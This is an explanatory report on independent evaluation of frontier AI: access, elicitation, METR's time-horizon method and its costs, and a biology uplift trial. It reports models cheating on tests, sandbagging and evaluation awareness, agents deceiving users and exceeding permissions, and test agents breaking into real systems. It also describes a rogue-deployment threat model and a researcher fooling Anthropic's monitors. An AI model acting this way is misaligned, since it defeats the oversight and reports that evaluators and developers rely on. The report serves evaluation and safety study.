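# Independent assessment of AI capabilities and risks: the expertise, methods and money it takes

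## What a third-party assessment of an AI system is and how one is carried out

In a third-party assessment of an AI system, people who did not build the system and do not own or buy it examine what it can do and how dangerous it is. These systems are mostly large general-purpose models, which write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies that build the most capable of these models are called frontier developers. Assessors include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, commercial testing firms, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

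Third-party AI assessment is a young practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Insurers, investors and governments would like to know whether a model is safe, but few can find out for themselves. The staff, equipment and money needed to find out depend on how an assessment works.

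### Capability evaluation, risk assessment and audit

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or finishing a long programming task. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely harm is and how bad it would be, given the model's capabilities, its safeguards and how people use it. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that is not public.

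OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from the spring of 2026, did well on hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it about three months ahead of the trend. This finding about capability sounds alarming on its own, but OpenAI released the model with strengthened safeguards against misuse, monitored what users asked for, and banned accounts that raised too many warnings. To estimate risk from the score, an assessor has to judge how often a determined attacker would get past the safeguards, how soon the monitoring would catch one who did, and how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have. An auditor would want to know whether the monitoring exists and works as OpenAI describes, which requires logs and interviews more than hacking tests. The news site Transformer acknowledged in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the safeguards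 might well hold, but argued that outside testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company need not listen to them.

Other tests measure a model's conduct. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, whatever its skills. A model that scores high on a hacking test could still do well on a safety evaluation if it reliably refused to hack for criminals.

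All such results are narrower than they look. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats them as a biochemist treats laboratory measurements. A test of whether a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols measures only that skill. Success on it is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap.

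### First, second and third parties

In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party assessment, the tester has a working relationship with the developer, for instance as an invited expert. A third party is independent of the developer, though people disagree about how independent it must be. The speaker in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* counts the AI Security Institute as a second party, along with the network of people OpenAI recruits to attack its models, and reserves "third party" for any journalist, researcher or well-meaning hacker who reports a flaw. The institute calls itself a third-party evaluator, which fits because it neither builds nor sells the models, but it has access to unreleased models only because developers allow it.

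Outside assessment is useful because readers cannot tell whether a developer's own results are careful or flattering. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that test a model on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make much broader claims. Published results rarely give the precise conditions of a test, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and outsiders cannot see whether the company softened or withheld bad news. But a developer's staff know the model better than anyone, so *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, treats outside work as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement.

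More openness would help only up to a point. Some of the missing information could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The claim that a model will not help anyone make a weapon also cannot be checked the way a mathematical proof can. When an OpenAI model solved ten open problems, Tech Policy Press noted, anyone could download the machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes.

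### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

An assessment starts from a particular harm, say a novice making a biological weapon, and sets out the steps by which a model could contribute to it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this risk modelling. Without it, assessors cannot turn test results into judgements of risk. The work needs biologists, chemists or security specialists, and often highly sensitive information about who might attack and how, which gives state bodies an advantage.

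Testers then design the assessment around the threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several designs. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough, and they can stop there if the new model is weaker in every area tested. In a bottleneck assessment, they test the particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, also called an uplift trial, novices attempt a harmless imitation of the dangerous steps, some with the model's help and some without. Testers use the difference in the two groups' success rates to estimate how much the model helps.

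Most of the tasks are either questions or small jobs. Domain experts write the questions and a marking scheme, and a second model marks the answers after testers have calibrated it against human markers. For hacking, the usual job is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find text hidden in a target computer. Machine-learning engineers build the software that runs the tests. A test can easily measure the wrong skill. For example, a capture-the-flag exercise may measure talent for puzzles more than the ability to attack real systems.

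Tasks also need replacing once the best models score near the maximum, because the test no longer separates them, and the replacement can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a client who wanted a harder hacking test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Statistical methods can reduce the cost of testing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a model from educational and psychological testing to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items could replace the whole set, a saving of 97 to 99%. This makes existing tests cheaper to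 run, but somebody still has to write the items and keep them out of the developers' training data. The testing firm behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes its results but keeps the items private to keep them out of training data.

### Getting access

An assessor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer can. White-box access lets the assessor examine the model's internal workings, training and logs. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this allows the evaluator to observe a model during training and speak directly to staff.

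Real arrangements often fall between these. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). By contrast, testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection to a model with other testing groups and soon reach its usage limit. The depth of access limits how much confidence a finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

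Lawyers help arrange access by settling what the assessor may see, how it must protect the material and what it may publish. People who test a product without an agreement risk having the developer treat their probing as abuse. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposed safe harbours to protect those who test in good faith.

### Elicitation, and running the tests

A model that fails to break into a mock network may lack the skill, or it may have refused, run out of computing allowance or had no decent tools. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance the model is capable of, to rule out explanations other than a lack of skill. The AI Security Institute lists the main techniques: better prompts, adjusted settings, further training on similar tasks, ways round the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools such as internet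 access or queries it repeatedly. This is machine-learning engineering, and it takes time. If the assessor does it badly, the test understates the risk, because a patient attacker may later get more out of the model than the assessor did. Tuning the prompts on the test tasks themselves inflates the score, so careful testers keep one set of tasks for practice and another for measurement.

The scores that Epoch AI collected in 2026 give some idea of how much these choices vary. Many testers report a model's average success rate on a single attempt, while OpenAI, in its tests on simulated networks, counts a success if any one of 16 attempts works. A tester who keeps hitting a usage cap cannot make 16 attempts at a long task.

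Time presses in the same direction. The AI Security Institute planned its testing in tiers, with a worrying result in one tier triggering the next:

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly an uplift trial | Several weeks |

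Some testers told Axios that they now get days to test a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. That is enough time for the light tier of assessment on the institute's timetable, but the institute describes this tier as low in accuracy and a poor guide to the most a model can do.

Assessors also need secure computing and security engineers to run the tests, because without them a test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to detect. Several accidents in the summer of 2026 showed this risk. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards when they measure its hacking skill. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)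 describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment let them reach the internet. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access, to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, which included tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests.

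### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. Somebody has to read at least a sample of transcripts, because the score doesn't show whether the model solved the task or cheated. In Gray Swan's tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of its runs on ordinary tasks. Readers also catch faults in the test, such as a task that no one could complete. Reading transcripts requires engineers who know how the software should behave and specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer.

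Testers also check transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the assessor learns little about how it will behave in use. The model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the test understates the risk, and better prompts may not fix the problem.

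The best recent figures on evaluation awareness come from Anthropic and are set out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so it doesn't mean that 43% of the tests were worthless. cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of either the direction or the size of the effect. An assessor with black-box access could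 not have produced the figure, because it depends on reading the model's internal states.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical checks could detect naive sandbagging, though a model that hid its ability more skilfully might still escape detection.

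### Comparing with people, judging the risk, publishing

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks, which is called a human baseline. Before the test begins, statisticians have to decide who the participants should be, how long they have, whether they may use the internet, whether they are paid to try hard, and how many are needed to detect a difference. If the concern is about novices, for example, the baseline should come from novices rather than professors.

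The assessor can then turn to the risk itself. Risk assessments usually take the form of an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, argues from numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with the developer's intentions) is low. A reviewer checks the argument for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. No single profession has all the skills this takes, so people who understand the tests need to debate the argument with people who understand the threat.

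Before publication, lawyers and security staff remove anything from the report that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and in some cases regulators, and shorter or redacted versions to everyone else. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. Reports also change. When Anthropic planned changes to part of its February 2026 risk report after review, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed.

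### What public evidence can settle: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Some assessors have no special access and work from what others have published. The research group Epoch AI assessed Claude Mythos Preview this way in June 2026. Anthropic had announced the model in April as a leap in hacking skill and given it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Many people doubted the leap. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that third-party testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits.

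Epoch AI began by splitting Anthropic's claim into two skills, discovering weaknesses in software and developing exploits, which are ways of using known weaknesses. The public evidence on exploits was good. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from three to 13 months, so it is much more certain that there was a jump than how large it was. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

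The two models had looked so similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so both models scored near the top. Harder tests that came out later showed a difference between them.

Epoch AI could not reach a firm answer on how good Mythos Preview was at discovering flaws. No benchmark of that skill was hard enough to measure further improvement. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and people who look harder find more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that had reportedly been through several AI scanners already, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch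 AI judged it very capable at discovery, with fewer false positives than its predecessors, but could not say how much better it was on a fixed budget.

An experiment could compare the old model with the new one by running both on the same code with the same budget, but that requires access to both models. The AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI had to read some of the institute's scores off published charts. It also had to leave out one of the most informative results, a simulated network that Mythos Preview fully took over in three of ten attempts and every other model in none, because the institute had not published the average score that Epoch AI's index required. Outsiders working from public evidence can correct a careless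 comparison, as Epoch AI did, but they depend on what people with access choose to publish.

### The parts of independence

An assessor that uses only public evidence can publish without anyone's permission. One that wants to see more has to negotiate with the developer and may give up some independence in return for access. An assessor can be independent in some respects but quite dependent in others.

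Money is the most obvious tie between an evaluator and the company it examines. An evaluator with one large client has a reason to keep that client happy, whatever the contract says. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

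Staff ties are harder to avoid. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These would shrink the pool of available assessors, because most of the expertise is inside the companies, as an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) acknowledges. The piece argues that METR, the big audit firms and others already have much of the needed talent, and that what is missing is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. That may be true for a few assessments a year, but if every frontier developer needed one for every major model, a rule that excluded recent employees would make it harder to find enough qualified assessors.

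The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessors who check the developer's own tests, those who apply their own methods, and those who only provide the developer with extra labour. Only an assessor with its own methods is likely to find a danger that the developer never thought to test for. But formal freedom to choose methods may not be enough. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and limited connections to the same cause. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a similar concern about evaluators inside companies, whose work may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

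Finally, an assessor can lack control of publication even when nobody interferes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, states its terms openly. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. A reader may reasonably trust that review, but would not have seen it if Anthropic had used its veto.

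## METR: what a small non-profit needs to measure what AI agents can do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which published that review, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023. It studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on a computer, to find out whether developers are on the way to losing control of them.

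METR is best known for a chart of the longest software tasks the best agents can complete. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a profile that first ran in the New York Times, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the chart for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up.

### Staff, money and what METR refuses

The profile put METR's staff at 30 in April 2026. METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and a policy team. Such people are hard to hire. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a forum post as elizabethbarnes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and that METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work for the developers and has to compete with them for talent.

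METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $548,000 grant in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $428,000 in matching funds.

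METR takes no payment from AI companies, and no donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept free use of the companies' models. Companies meter that use in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and agents working on long tasks use a great many. If developers stopped providing free access, METR would have to raise more money or test less.

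Security is another expense. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

### How the time horizon works

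Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring agents by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the agents can complete. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, starts from a typical result, a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This means METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The model may need much less time, since agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

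METR first pays people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which reduces the effect of a single slow worker. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

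An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, the chance of success depends on the gap between the length of the task and the agent's horizon. With both on a logarithmic scale, the formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

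Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The logarithm makes every doubling of task length count equally, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to 16.

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at a one-hour task, three of six at a four-hour task and one of six at a 16-hour task. The best-fitting curve has a 50% time horizon of four hours and a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed four times in five, is about 73 minutes. If the agent had succeeded at the 16-hour task three times instead of once, the refitted curve would have a 50% horizon of about ten hours. If it had succeeded every time on all three tasks, the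 data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

The 50% figure is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone relying on an agent might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

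### What one evaluation takes

Before the main test, METR's engineers choose the model's scaffolding and adjust it on a small group of practice tasks. The main test consists of about 1,000 runs. In principle these would finish in a day, but the software breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some runs. Staff then look for cheating with other models, keyword searches and their own reading, and several people review the suspicious runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

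With so few staff, METR can't cover every model. In spring 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR saves some engineering work by sharing tools with other assessors. It wrote its own testing software in 2023 but has since moved to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed and gives away. METR also released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses.

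### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's original measure, in 2025, used 170 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one in which people took about eight hours to speed up a program for testing share-trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Only 14 of the tasks were at least that long, and METR had human timings for six of those 14.

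METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Such estimates can come from experts or from how long staff took when they checked a task.

The original tasks showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the revised tasks, compared with 165 on the original ones. Estimates for individual models changed much more, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

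*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much the human timings affect METR's results. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, so a task that many people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore support a claim about the speed of progress better than a claim that a given model can do a 12-hour task, for example. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too, but this remains untested.

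### Why the cost rises as models improve

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. As models improve, those tasks have to be longer, and METR has to pay people for more hours of work to measure how long the tasks take them. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such tasks, since many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do them.

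Testing agents on longer tasks costs more. Suppose METR wants 20 new tasks of 80 hours each and pays three experts $50 an hour to attempt each task. The experts would cost 20 × 3 × 80 × $50, or $240,000. If an agent uses $200 worth of tokens per attempt, six attempts at each task would cost another $24,000. Expert costs rise in proportion to task length, and this example assumes that token costs do too. The wage is METR's minimum, but the other figures are assumptions.

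| Length of each task | Time per expert, full-time | Paying the experts | Running one model | Total for the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 week | $120,000 | $12,000 | $132,000 |
| 80 hours | 2 weeks | $240,000 | $24,000 | $264,000 |
| 160 hours | 4 weeks | $480,000 | $48,000 | $528,000 |
| 320 hours | 8 weeks | $960,000 | $96,000 | $1,056,000 |

If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, METR would have to move from 40-hour to 320-hour tasks in about 13 months. Timing experts on the 160-hour tasks and running one model on them would use nearly all of the $548,000 grant. The actual cost would be higher because some experts fail. If a third of attempts at the 80-hour tasks failed, METR would have to pay experts $360,000 for 90 attempts to get 60 usable times. The budget also leaves out the engineers who write and repair the tasks and read the transcripts.

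METR pays the experts once for each set of tasks, but it incurs running costs for every model it tests. Testing ten models on the 80-hour tasks would cost another $240,000 at these prices, as much as the experts. METR gets free tokens, which cover most of this expense, but an assessor without them would have to budget for it.

### When agents outgrow the tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve, so the interval widens when only a few tasks determine the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. In *I underestimated AI capabilities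 (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also declined to take the figure literally, because the set has few very long tasks and METR had more often guessed how long those take humans.

METR's staff say that the estimates are noisy, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It has also tried to narrow the ranges by adding long tasks. The January revision cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the upper limit for Opus 4.6, which came out the next month, was more than five times the central estimate.

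Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The table gives the results beside the figures for the two Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October.

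| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

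METR did not consider any of the figures from its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on scores from other tests that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

In November METR published a larger set of tests, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues add in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

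### Whether software tasks stand for other work

Most jobs don't resemble METR's tasks, which are self-contained, precisely specified and easy for a computer to mark. People at work rely on what they already know about a project, deal with colleagues and change their goals as they go, and they may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. In January 2026 the researcher Nathan Witkin went further and called the method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless".

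METR agrees that the tasks are narrow. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would be faster. When METR applied the measure to other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of marking it automatically. The results from other fields answer the criticism that the trend exists only in software, but none of these findings support reading the chart as a forecast about jobs.

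METR's own experiments also show that a longer horizon need not make people more productive. In a randomised trial published in 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The horizon was already growing quickly at the time. In early 2026, METR estimated that the tools had probably begun to speed developers up, by about 20%.

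The November tests included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results. Such tests are closer to what research involves, but they are expensive for a small organisation because its own experts have to mark the answers.

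Developers could also raise their scores without making their models much more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a company could train a model on many machine-learning and cybersecurity problems like METR's. By the post's count, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models of late 2025, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the horizon. METR keeps some tasks private, but that doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones.

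### The Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether agents would do something harmful and whether their developers would notice, neither of which a time horizon shows. The report was published on 19 May 2026, after an exercise from February to March that covered the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information that included how they used those models. METR also needed lawyers, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on structuring the exercise and negotiating the agreements.

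The main danger METR considered was a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

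METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress took little effort to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, its own tests and the companies, which reported some of them privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what the user had allowed, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

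METR also examined whether the companies would catch an agent that misbehaved. In one of its earlier experiments, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, agents worked on ordinary tasks while secretly pursuing another task, and a second model tried to spot them. For the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for them.

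Much of this depended on what the companies told METR. They described their own monitoring and said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Their statement about training matters because monitors that read a model's reasoning are much less useful if training has taught the model to write what reviewers like to see. An assessor can't confirm a company's account of its training just by using the finished model. METR's summary doesn't mention any hands-on test of the monitors at Google, Meta or OpenAI like the one at Anthropic.

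METR raised a related difficulty in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had caught and reported the model's fairly open misconduct, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misconduct. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Testing a model before its release can't determine whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

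According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR carried out a second round of risk assessments between August and October 2026. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and to disclose that the company had made redactions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

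## The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology

METR's time horizons measure what AI agents can do on a computer. Making a biological weapon also takes practical work in a laboratory, so assessors need uplift trials to measure how much a model helps a person do that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices carry out tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial had 153 participants, while earlier laboratory studies of the question had ten or fewer. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

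### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

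The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

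Active Site registered this measure before the trial began. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them did not know whose they were. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the sessions ended but before they learned who had been in which group.

### What it found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or that it more than doubled it.

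| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

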